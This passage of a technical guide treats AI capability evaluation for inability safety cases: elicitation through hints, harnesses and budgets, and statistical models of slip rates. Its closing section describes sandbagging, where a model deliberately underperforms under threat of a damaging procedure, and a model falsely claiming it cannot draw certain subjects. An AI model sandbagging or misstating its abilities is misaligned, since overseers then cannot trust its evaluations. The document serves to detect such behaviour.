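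Worked examples are harder to interpret because they can teach a method as well as show a format. For the security agent, an example of a correctly submitted secret string would show only the format, while a transcript of a similar break-in would also show how to attack. The evaluator can try the format example alone. If it raises the score as much as the full transcript does, the agent probably needed only the format.

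### A hint can create the success

Suppose the security agent breaks in only after the evaluator tells it which page of a website has the flaw. This shows that the agent can exploit the flaw, but not that it can find the flaw on its own.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a good way to check what a hint contributes. Four models had solved advanced mathematics problems but failed when researchers changed surface details, such as the names of variables. The researchers then gave the models the opening of an expert's solution, the opening of the model's own earlier solution, or no help. With the expert's opening, the models solved 90 problems that they failed without help, but failed 28 that they solved without help. Their own openings made no clear difference, so the benefit came from the expert's plan rather than from merely having a start.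 The models had solved the original problems, so they didn't completely lack the ability, but an evaluator who saw only the hinted successes would have overestimated how much of the work they could do alone.

It can also be a mistake to ignore successes that depend on a hint. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), models rarely gave certain solutions to logic puzzles when they were free to choose. When the prompt included facts that identified a particular solution, they found it 77% to 100% of the time, and did about as well on the rare solutions as on their usual one. The paper warns that these facts add information, so the result shows only what the models can do when given them.

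One way to judge a hint is to ask how easily an attacker could guess it. If the hint picks out one of m equally plausible options, and the agent succeeds with probability h when it has the right one, an attacker who puts a random option in each prompt will succeed with probability

h / m

Suppose the website has 50 pages, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time when it knows the right page. Guessing the page would then succeed in 0.8% of attempts. With 500 attempts on a private copy, the analyst would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the inability claim would be false even if the agent had never succeeded without the hint. If the hint is an original idea that the analyst could never have put on a list, a hinted success is much weaker evidence against the claim.

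Dividing a task into subtasks also gives the agent a hint, because it reveals the plan. But it shows where the agent gets stuck, which helps the evaluator decide what to change next. An agent that can do every step separately but not the whole attack may need a better memory or a larger budget.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a private set of the puzzle games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

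| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is at least 35 points at every level. The better harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for its best run compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other. An evaluator with only the Standard harness might have concluded that the games required a lot of reasoning, when much of that effort was probably making up for lost memory.

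ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The higher score matters more for an inability claim, since an attacker has no reason to choose a harness that handicaps the model. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building agents, reports an even larger gap with its own harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its test, compared with a listed score of 30.16%.

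When a model uses tools, it can be unclear whether the ability belongs to the model or to the tools. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own planners and maze solvers for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. An attacker wouldn't care about the distinction, and in this case would need to supply only a place to run code.

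A more elaborate harness doesn't always improve performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a winning entry that had its best run with all of its extra components switched off. Evaluators should therefore include a simple harness among those they test.

### Scores that keep rising with the budget

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table shows the average gains on five of the benchmarks.

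| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

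The two smallest gains, on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, should be interpreted differently because the budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled, while the budget for HealthBench grew more than 600-fold. A larger budget also doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. When the models could keep submitting answers without learning whether they were right, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating itself.

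The other two benchmarks were cyber tests, where gains from larger budgets have been especially persistent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which the analyst could easily afford. In simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

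A fixed budget is most misleading on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. An evaluator can use this relationship to check whether a budget was large enough, though the relationship varies a good deal and was measured only on cyber and software tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

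AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests to make models easier to compare over time, but it acknowledges that the limit artificially lowers success rates. A reviewer shouldn't accept a score from such a test as evidence that a model can't do longer tasks.

### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many set-ups can make the best one look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the agent has a 20% chance of solving each task whichever prompt is used. Through luck alone, the best prompt will score about 31% on average, and there is a 71% chance that at least one will reach 30%.

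For m equally good prompts, n tasks and a true success rate of p, the expected best score is roughly

p + z × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where z is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution, or about 1.87 for 20 prompts. With 500 tasks instead of 50, the best score would be only about 23%. The formula assumes that the agent is equally likely to solve every task. If it always solved the same ten tasks and no others, every prompt would score exactly 20%.

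The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The winning prompt would then average 20% again. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It lists tuning on the tasks used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. For the ARC Prize entry with the unused machinery, results on the public games likewise didn't reliably predict the official score.

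With 50 tasks, this split leaves only 10 to 15 for the final score. If the final set has ten tasks, an agent that solves each one 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing them all, so a small held-out set could make a capable agent look incapable.

Reporting the best score on the tuning tasks makes a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the cautious side for an inability claim. If the developer in the example had agreed to make the claim only if the score stayed below 30%, it would have a 71% chance of wrongly giving up the claim, but it wouldn't clear a dangerous model because of this error. But if an evaluator tunes a baseline that the model has to beat, such as an older model's score, luck raises the baseline and makes the new model look safer.

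The right score also depends on how many prompts the attacker can try. The custom server allows one attempt, so the attacker has to choose a prompt in advance, and the held-out score applies. On the commercial server, the attacker can try all 20 prompts on a private copy, so the evaluator should count a task as solved if any prompt solved it, and state the total number of attempts, as with pass@k.

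### When to stop, and what stopping shows

There is always another prompt to try, so an evaluator needs a rule for stopping. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising when the budget runs out:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They describe a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. If an agent scores 29.5% at 5 million tokens and 30% at 10 million, the gain is 0.5 / log₁₀(2), or about 1.7 points per tenfold increase, so the evaluator should continue. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six tested on HealthBench had leveled off.

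A single run can change the verdict. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, the gain per tenfold increase in budget stays below 1 point if one run first succeeds in the second half of its budget, but exceeds 1 point if two do. Even if none do, the upper bound from the last section is about 0.6% of runs, which still allows a gain of 2 points per tenfold increase.

Other stopping rules serve different purposes. Irregular uses cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost usually falls as the budget grows and then rises again, and AISI suggests looking for the low point. That budget may be the most efficient, but it may be too small for the hardest tasks, and there is no low point if the agent never succeeds. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test of one set-up once the estimate is precise or stable enough. It doesn't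 show when to stop looking for a better set-up.

For elicitation as a whole, a reasonable rule might be:

1. Choose a unit of effort, such as a day of an engineer's work or $1,000 of computing, and the smallest gain that would matter to the claim.
2. After each unit, measure the gain over plain retries.
3. Continue at least until the effort matches what the attacker named in the claim could afford.
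4. Then stop when several different kinds of change in a row have each gained less than the chosen amount.

The last step is to try different kinds of change, because a single change that fails to raise the score can be misleading. In the Standard harness, Astra's score fell from 35.2% to 17.5% when its reasoning effort went from none to low. It reached 62.7% at maximum effort, but an evaluator who changed only the effort would still have missed the 99.9% Astra scored in the other harness.

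On HealthBench, an evaluator who tried only larger budgets would have stopped too early. Increasing the budget more than 600-fold gained almost nothing, but allowing repeated submissions raised the share of runs that reached a fixed quality mark by 14.2 percentage points. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same number of tokens among ten short runs instead of one long one, the share with at least one answer that reached the mark rose from 50.1% to 78.4%. These scores count the best answer, so a user would have to recognize it, and the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

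A plateau therefore shows only that the methods tried so far won't improve performance much further, and a better method may still exist. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have, so one missing method could make a large difference. Under the protocol, researchers should also report what didn't work, which lets a reviewer look for methods that nobody tried. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the untried methods were two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, and rewording the prompt could not have turned them on.

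## Estimate slips with a latent-variable model

The agent will still fail some tasks after the evaluator has improved its prompts, tools and budget. How strongly those failures suggest that it lacks the ability depends on the slip rate, which is how often an agent with the ability would fail anyway. Nobody can observe the slip rate or the ability directly, so both are latent variables that have to be inferred from results. Teachers face the same problem when a student who understands fractions miscopies a number, and researchers in educational testing have developed three statistical models that allow for such mistakes.

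### DINA: skills, slips and guesses

DINA stands for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate". It starts from a list of the skills that each task needs. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, define it with five symbols, written here in a slightly simpler form:

- α_k is 1 if the test-taker has skill k, and 0 if not.
- q_jk is 1 if task j needs skill k, and 0 if not. The full table of these ones and zeros is called the Q-matrix.
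- ξ_j is 1 if the test-taker has every skill that task j needs, and 0 otherwise.
- s_j is the slip rate, the probability of failing task j despite having every skill it needs.
- g_j is the guess rate, the probability of succeeding at task j without at least one of those skills.

The probability of success then depends only on ξ_j:

P(success on task j) = 1 − s_j if ξ_j = 1, and g_j if ξ_j = 0

Suppose the server task needs two skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it. An agent with both succeeds with probability 1 − s. An agent that is excellent at exploiting flaws but can't find them succeeds only with probability g, because under DINA strength in one skill never makes up for the lack of another. The only restriction on the two rates is that 1 − s must be greater than g, so having both skills always raises the chance of success.

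*Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability. It attributes slips to inattention or randomness, and guesses to chance or a shortcut. It also warns that such theories were made to describe people and need adapting to AI.

### The four-parameter curve

Item response theory uses a continuous scale of ability instead of a list of skills. Its four-parameter logistic curve gives the probability of success as

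P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the difficulty of the task. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the success rate rises as ability passes b. The floor, c, is the success rate of a very weak test-taker, such as 0.25 on a question with four options. The ceiling, d, is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong one, so 1 − d serves as a slip rate. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traces the ceiling to a 1981 report by Barton and Lord, who added it to allow for accidental mistakes by very able people.

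Simpler versions of the curve fix the ceiling d at 1, which can make careless errors look like a lack of ability. For example, if a is 1 and d is 1, a language model with an ability of 3 has about a 0.2% chance of getting a four-option question of difficulty −3 wrong, so a handful of such errors would pull its ability estimate well below 3. If d is 0.95, the chance is about 5%, and the same errors lower the estimate much less. Leaving out slips therefore tends to underestimate ability, which is the dangerous error for an inability argument.

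### Judging an error by the answers around it

The third approach comes from software that tutors students. Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps a running estimate of whether a student knows a skill and updates it after each answer. The contextual slip model builds on this by asking what the student did next. Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis*, give its central equation, which in words is

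P(slip at question N | wrong answer at N) = P(skill known at N | answers at N+1 and N+2)

A student's error was probably a slip if they probably knew the skill already and get the next two questions on it right, but it probably reflects a real gap if they probably didn't know the skill and get the next two wrong.

The same reasoning works for the security agent. Suppose the evaluator gives it a 50% chance of having a skill, with a slip rate of 30% and a guess rate of 2%. After the agent fails one task, the evaluator runs two more that need the same skill. Given all three results, the chance that the agent has the skill and the first failure was a slip is 99.7% if it passes both new tasks, 77% if it passes one and 3% if it passes neither. The order of students' answers matters because they can learn between questions, but an agent that starts each run with no memory of the last one can't,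 so its earlier runs are as informative as its later ones.

The method has two limitations that matter for agents. It can't be used to assess errors on the last two questions for a skill, because it relies on the answers to the next two questions. It also works poorly when questions need several skills in different combinations, as most agent tasks do, because the next two questions may test only some of the skills the first one did.

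### What five failures show

Suppose the agent fails a task five times in a row and never succeeds. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how plausible it was beforehand and by how well it predicts the results. If π is the prior probability that the agent has the skill, then after n independent failures

P(skill | n failures) = π × sⁿ / (π × sⁿ + (1 − π) × (1 − g)ⁿ)

If the prior probability that an agent has the skill is π = 0.5 and the guess rate is g = 0.02, an agent without the skill would fail all five attempts 90.4% of the time (0.98⁵). An agent with the skill and a slip rate of 0.3 would fail all five only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), so observing five failures lowers the probability that the agent has the skill to 0.3%. With a slip rate of 0.9, a skilled agent would fail all five 59% of the time, and the same observation lowers the probability only to 40%.

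| Slip rate | Probability of skill after five failures | Failures needed to bring it below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 16% | 14 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 54 |

An agent with a slip rate of 0.9 has the skill to break in but succeeds on only one attempt in ten, which is enough for an attacker who can retry.

The evaluator can't determine from the five failures which row of the table applies. An agent will fail every time if it has the skill but always slips, or if it lacks the skill and never guesses. Both explanations fit the results perfectly, and would fit five hundred failures just as well. Any conclusion about ability therefore depends on an assumption about the slip rate.

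*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes that assumption openly. It uses DINA to diagnose a single language model's weak skills, then generates training data to improve them. Because one model's results can't determine both its skills and the slip and guess rates, the paper fixes both rates at 0.1. With those values, five failures on a task that needs one skill would cut the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to less than 0.002%. Fixing the rates may be sensible for choosing training data, but in a safety case, choosing 0.1 would decide before any testing whether failures show missing capability.

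### Evidence about the slip rate

Easier tasks that need the same skill are probably the best place to start estimating how often an agent slips. If the agent exploits a simple flaw in 14 of 20 attempts, it evidently has some skill at exploiting flaws and slips about 30% of the time. Longer tasks give it more chances to slip. If an attack takes six such steps and the agent slips on each one independently 30% of the time, it will fail 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). An evaluator who used 30% for the whole attack would conclude from five failures that the agent almost certainly couldn't carry it out. Using 88%, the evaluator would still put the probability that it can at 37%.

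Repeated attempts help once they produce some successes, though a single success may tell us very little. An agent with the skill and a slip rate of 0.9 will succeed exactly once in 20 attempts 27% of the time. An agent without the skill but with a guess rate of 2% will do so just as often. A second success in those 20 attempts would raise the probability of skill from 50% to 84%. The result depends heavily on the guess rate. If the agent has to submit a long secret string, which it is very unlikely to guess, one genuine success is enough to show the skill.

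If twenty related models have shown the skill on other tasks, the share of them that fail this task is a rough estimate of its slip rate. DINA relies on this comparison, since it gives each task a single slip rate for all test-takers, but the agent under test may slip more or less often than the other models.

Successes after hints are useful too, if the hint prompts care without supplying knowledge. For example, the reminder "Check each address before you connect" contains no hacking knowledge, so if the agent starts to succeed after seeing it, its earlier failures were probably slips.

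### A cause that stops every attempt

So far, each slip has been a separate accident. But a single hidden cause can stop a capable agent on every attempt, which is why endless failures in one set-up still left a one-in-six chance of ability in the earlier example. Let u be the chance of such a cause, whether it is a missing tool, a filter or deliberate underperformance. While it is at work, the agent succeeds only as often as an agent without the skill would. After n failures,

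P(skill | n failures) = π × [(1 − u)sⁿ + u(1 − g)ⁿ] / (π × [(1 − u)sⁿ + u(1 − g)ⁿ] + (1 − π)(1 − g)ⁿ)

As n grows, the term for ordinary slips vanishes and the probability approaches a floor:

πu / (πu + 1 − π)

With a prior of 50% and a 10% chance of suppression, the floor on the probability of skill is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. With a slip rate of 0.3, the probability falls close to that floor after only five failures, reaching 9.3%. It would be 0.3% if nothing could suppress the skill. Almost all of the 9.3% is the possibility that the agent has the skill and something is suppressing it.

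The floor is much higher if the evaluator had good reason to expect the skill. Suppose an earlier version of the agent could do the task, and the evaluator gives the new version a 90% chance of having kept the ability. With the same 10% chance of suppression, the probability that the new version has the skill never falls below 47%, however many times it fails.

With a 50% prior, the evaluator could lower the floor to 1% only by showing through other means that the chance of suppression is about 1%.

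DINA assumes that a test-taker's results are independent once we know which skills it has. This assumption is easy to overlook because an average slip rate doesn't show whether it holds. Suppose two capable agents each fail 30% of their first attempts. The first slips independently, so it fails five times in a row 0.24% of the time. The second has a 10% chance of being suppressed throughout, in which case it fails about 98% of attempts, and otherwise it slips about 22% of the time. It fails five times in a row 9.1% of the time, or 37 times as often as the first. A test with one attempt per agent couldn't distinguish them.

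Some statistical models relax the assumption. In a joint testing exercise that covered cybersecurity, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared several and chose a hierarchical beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary, so results can cluster. The statistical model included variables for the number of tokens, access to tools, the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random an AI model's output is. Higher temperatures significantly reduced one AI model's success rate and left the other's unchanged. This kind of analysis can show which conditions are associated with failure, but it has no separate terms for ability and slips, and it can't detect a cause that was present in every run.

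### DINA on mathematics problems

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. They began with the results of 4,491 models on 1,324 problems. After dropping every model and problem with less than 5% correct, they had 2,765 models and 903 problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then used the results to revise which skills each problem needed.

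The average guess rate was 0.15. The average slip rate is unclear because the paper describes its figure of 0.53 in two ways. It defines the figure as the success rate of a model with all the required skills, which would make the slip rate 0.47. But it also calls 0.53 a slip rate and reports that the value is higher for harder problems, as one would expect of slips. On either reading, a model with every listed skill fails about half the time. If the initial probability that a model has the ability is 50%, five independent failures at those rates would lower it to between 5% and 9%.

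Carrying those figures over to a safety case would be a mistake. The data contain only one result per model and problem, so nobody can check whether the supposed slips would disappear on a second attempt. Some may be failures on a skill that isn't among the 28. The 5% cutoff also removed the problems that almost every model fails, which are the ones most like the tasks in an inability argument.

In a simulation with 30 skills, 1,000 tasks, 3,000 test-takers and slip and guess rates of 0.3, the method classified 98% of individual skills correctly. It got every skill right for only 61% of test-takers, but this rose to 94% with 2,000 tasks. However, the simulated results followed DINA's rules, and the slip rates were lower than those in the real data.

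On the real data, the models' average skill estimates correlated at 0.96 with their plain accuracy. This supports the method's ranking of the models, but it is little evidence that the method can tell a slip from a missing skill, because a method that confused the two could rank the models in the same order.

### When the ceiling finds a broken question

Land and Bikel used the four-parameter curve to look for faulty questions rather than slips by models. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice questions in seven benchmarks. After estimating each model's ability, they fitted the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second fit is better, stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong.

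Of the 200 items that this comparison ranked as most suspicious, 95% had a wrong official answer, excluding items with no single best answer. One official answer was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The comparison flagged 874 items in total, of which 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items. Land and Bikel didn't have people check all of these items. They relied on GPT-5.4 to weigh the judgments of several strong models. Their own review found that it sometimes upheld an official answer when the item was a matter of opinion.

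Treating every low ceiling on these items as a high slip rate would have badly misled an evaluator. When strong models keep failing, the answer key may be wrong, the question may have no single answer, or the task may be too hard for all of them. Most items showed no sign of slips, with 12,357 of the 19,164 having a ceiling above 0.999 in an ordinary four-parameter fit. This doesn't suggest that agents' slip rates are low, because a long cyberattack offers many more chances to slip than a multiple-choice question.

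*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a slip term was worth including. The researchers fitted curves to the responses of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, which measure behaviors such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. Adding a ceiling to the curves to allow for slips didn't improve the fit on any of the eight, by a standard measure that penalizes extra parameters. But these benchmarks mostly measure propensities, and each model gave one response per item with randomness set to zero, so the result doesn't rule out slips on tests of capability. The researchers also used improbable patterns of answers to look for sandbagging.

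### Add propensity to ability

A system can also fail because it tends to do the wrong thing. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model this with a curve that has two sides. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average. A very cautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, so either tendency can cause a failure. If t is the strength of the tendency,

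P(success) = A × σ(a(t − low)) × σ(a(high − t))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), "low" and "high" are the limits of the range of t that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If there is no upper limit, the formula turns into an ordinary ability curve.

The researchers used system prompts to push twelve models toward or away from four tendencies, and the measured values mostly moved as intended. They then tested whether tendencies help predict success on 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text. The relevant tendency was answering beyond what the model knows. A model with too little of it may withhold an answer it could have given, and one with too much will invent answers.

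Predictions based on 18 kinds of ability improved slightly when they also accounted for this tendency. AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, rose by 0.016 to 0.019 from a starting point of 0.67 to 0.69. A coin toss would score 0.5. On six other benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, but produced no significant gain when it had.

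The gains are small, but an evaluator could use the idea to check whether a model fails because it is timid. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) follows up with further rubrics and banks of test items. The method would be much harder to apply to a model that conceals its tendencies, because the researchers set the tendencies themselves and wrote questions that made them easy to see.

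### Dangerous-capability data

None of these three lines of work used tests of dangerous capabilities. Two other groups have fitted item response models to results from tests of dangerous knowledge, but their models have no slip term.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions in chemistry and biology. They fixed the guess rate at 0.25 and the ceiling at 1, and they scored empty or unreadable replies as wrong. A silent filter or a formatting error would therefore lower a model's estimated knowledge, because the statistical model has no separate term for such failures. Most of the questions were about general science, and only 304 concerned specific hazards. Accuracy on those 304 ranked the models in nearly the same order as accuracy on the full set.

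In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) included answers from 29 models to WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions about biology relevant to weapons. They used a curve with neither a floor nor a ceiling. Across their six benchmarks, the predicted score for an item was typically within 0.04 of the observed one, so the curve described the data well. On WMDP-Bio, they counted correct answers as unsafe and wrong ones as safe, so a model that knows an answer but slips is scored as safe on that question. This does little harm when the aim is to rank models efficiently, as it was here, but someone arguing that a model lacks a capability can't use the estimate without first accounting for slips.

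### Who decides which skills a task needs?

The results of a DINA analysis depend on how the analyst builds the Q-matrix. In *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which diagnoses language models in finance, experts decided which concepts each question required. Liu and colleagues started theirs from clusters of similar text. A different analyst could write a different Q-matrix, which would reclassify some slips as missing skills, or the reverse.

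If the list omits a skill that the task needs, a model may fail for lack of it, and the analysis will count the failure as a slip. This exaggerates the model's ability, which is the safer error when arguing that the model lacks a capability. Listing a skill that the task doesn't need is riskier, because a model may succeed without it and have its success counted as a lucky guess, which hides ability. Evaluators of safety cases should therefore be quick to remove any skill that looks optional.

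Some evidence suggests that these lists are reasonable. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model name the skills behind 9,523 benchmark items, merged those skills into 100 and estimated the skills of 3,811 models. Three people with engineering degrees checked a sample of 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 83.6% by majority vote. But they judged only whether the question needed the named skill, and weren't asked whether the list had missed any.

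Fixing the map of skills in advance also makes the results repeatable. When Arda and colleagues retrained their statistical model from different random starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average. For a rival method that learned its own unnamed dimensions, the correlation was about zero, and at most 0.43 after the researchers rotated its results to match. The rival predicted answers to new questions somewhat better (AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.72). A wrong map would produce the same wrong profile every time, so repeatability doesn't show that the map is correct.

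The data can correct some errors in the map of which skills each task requires. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, the text of one problem suggested it was about complex numbers, but the pattern of results moved it to solving equations. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves when results alone can determine the whole map. One condition is that every skill has at least one task that requires only that skill. A cautious evaluator could also repeat the analysis with several plausible maps and report the highest estimate of ability.

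### Different answers that fit equally well

Even with the correct map, the slip and guess rates may be impossible to determine. Statisticians call a model identifiable if no two sets of values predict exactly the same results. Gu and Xu prove that DINA is identifiable when three conditions hold, and only then:

1. Every skill has a task that needs only that skill.
2. At least three tasks need each skill.
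3. After setting aside one single-skill task for each skill, no two skills are needed by exactly the same remaining tasks.

They give an example in which the third condition fails. One task needs only the first skill, one needs only the second and the other eight need both. A cyber test could easily look like this, with one exercise in finding flaws, one in exploiting them and eight complete break-ins. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, one solution put the guess rates for the two single-skill tasks at 0.20 each. Another put them at 0.32 and 0.05, with slightly different proportions of test-takers having each skill. Both solutions fitted the data equally well, so more test-takers wouldn't help. Adding one more task that needed only one of the skills would solve the problem.

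These conditions depend only on the Q-matrix, so an evaluator can check them before running any tests. But the proof also assumes that every combination of skills exists among the test-takers, which is a serious obstacle for inability arguments. The slip rate of a dangerous task is the failure rate of systems that have the skills for it, and if the developer is right, there may be no such systems to observe. The evaluator then has to estimate the rate from easier tasks, as in the example of the six-step attack, and justify the extrapolation.

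### Too few models, and too much alike

School tests often have thousands of test-takers, while a developer may have only a dozen models worth comparing. Land and Bikel tested the effect of using fewer models by removing some from their set of 114. With the full set, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabeled, compared with 90% for 29 models and 71% for seven. Even the full set amounts to fewer than 114 independent test-takers, because models that share training data tend to make the same mistakes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) adds that the estimates depend on which models are in the group, so a task's estimated difficulty can change when the group does.

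Researchers usually respond by estimating fewer quantities and assuming more. Jin and colleagues had only 12 models, so they gave every question the same discrimination. When they recalculated the difficulties with one model left out at a time, the ranking hardly changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and selected the 25 items that best separated the models in the first half. On one benchmark, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that discouraged extreme values.

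These remedies work well for ranking models but are less convincing for slip rates, because with little data the estimate will stay close to whatever the analyst assumed. The table of five failures shows how much depends on that assumption. A developer who reports a probability of ability should therefore give it for a range of slip rates and for more than one value of u.

### A pattern is not a cause

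A fitted slip rate measures how often a system fails tasks that it seems able to do, but doesn't identify what went wrong. Land and Bikel point out that a mislabeled question and a question with a very tempting wrong option can produce the same pattern of answers, so they treat the questions they flag as a list to review. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, likewise notes that when a test flags an item because models of equal ability get different results on it, the flag doesn't explain the difference.

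Research on students suggests that "careless" can refer to different things. Zhang and colleagues compared the contextual slip model with a new measure that uses behavior, such as time spent on a question, to predict errors that a student's knowledge doesn't explain. They applied both to 181 students playing a game about decimals. The two measures didn't identify the same errors as careless. Students with more contextual slips did better on a later test, while students who were more careless by the new measure did worse.

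Other evidence about how a system worked can still help. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy with the length of the reasoning that models write before answering. In a study of more than 80 open models on mathematics problems, the more able models tended to write more. Adding length made estimates of ability more precise in theory and in simulations. But if some hidden cause cut a model's reasoning short and also made it fail, the analysis would treat both the short reasoning and the failure as signs of low ability.

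The transcripts are a better guide to why the agent failed, but the fitted model can show which ones to read first. These are the transcripts of tasks that the agent keeps failing even though it seems to have the skills.

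## Check whether the model is holding back, and train it on the task

An agent may keep failing tasks it seems to have the skills for because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging is one of the hidden causes that, in the last section, kept the probability of skill from falling below a floor. An evaluator can try to lower that floor by looking for signs of sandbagging, or by training the model on the task until any sandbagging should have stopped.

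Signs of sandbagging are hard to interpret because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, the evaluator has to compare the model's performance with an ability that may be unknown. The paper avoids this problem with a harmless task. The model answers ordinary data-analysis questions, but its instructions say that a good score would show it could falsify research results. They also say that it has already answered ten questions correctly, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will undergo a procedure that significantly damages its abilities. An evaluator who knows how well the model usually does on such questions can see whether the threat lowers its score. A drop would show that the model has a propensity to sandbag, but not that it sandbagged on any particular dangerous test.

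### Denying, refusing and sandbagging

A sandbagging model does a task worse than it could, and may look as if it is trying. This differs from refusing the task or claiming, perhaps falsely, to be unable to do it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts sandbagging with most other worries about misaligned models, which concern models that do well on the measured task.

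Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 blog post, shows how easy it is to confuse the three. A researcher asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw various subjects with text characters. The model said it could draw a cat, a mango and two friends, but said it could not draw a bomb, death or tear gas. About three-quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects produced this split, and none produced the opposite one. The model can draw with text, so an evaluator who relied on its answers would have wrongly recorded that it lacked the ability.

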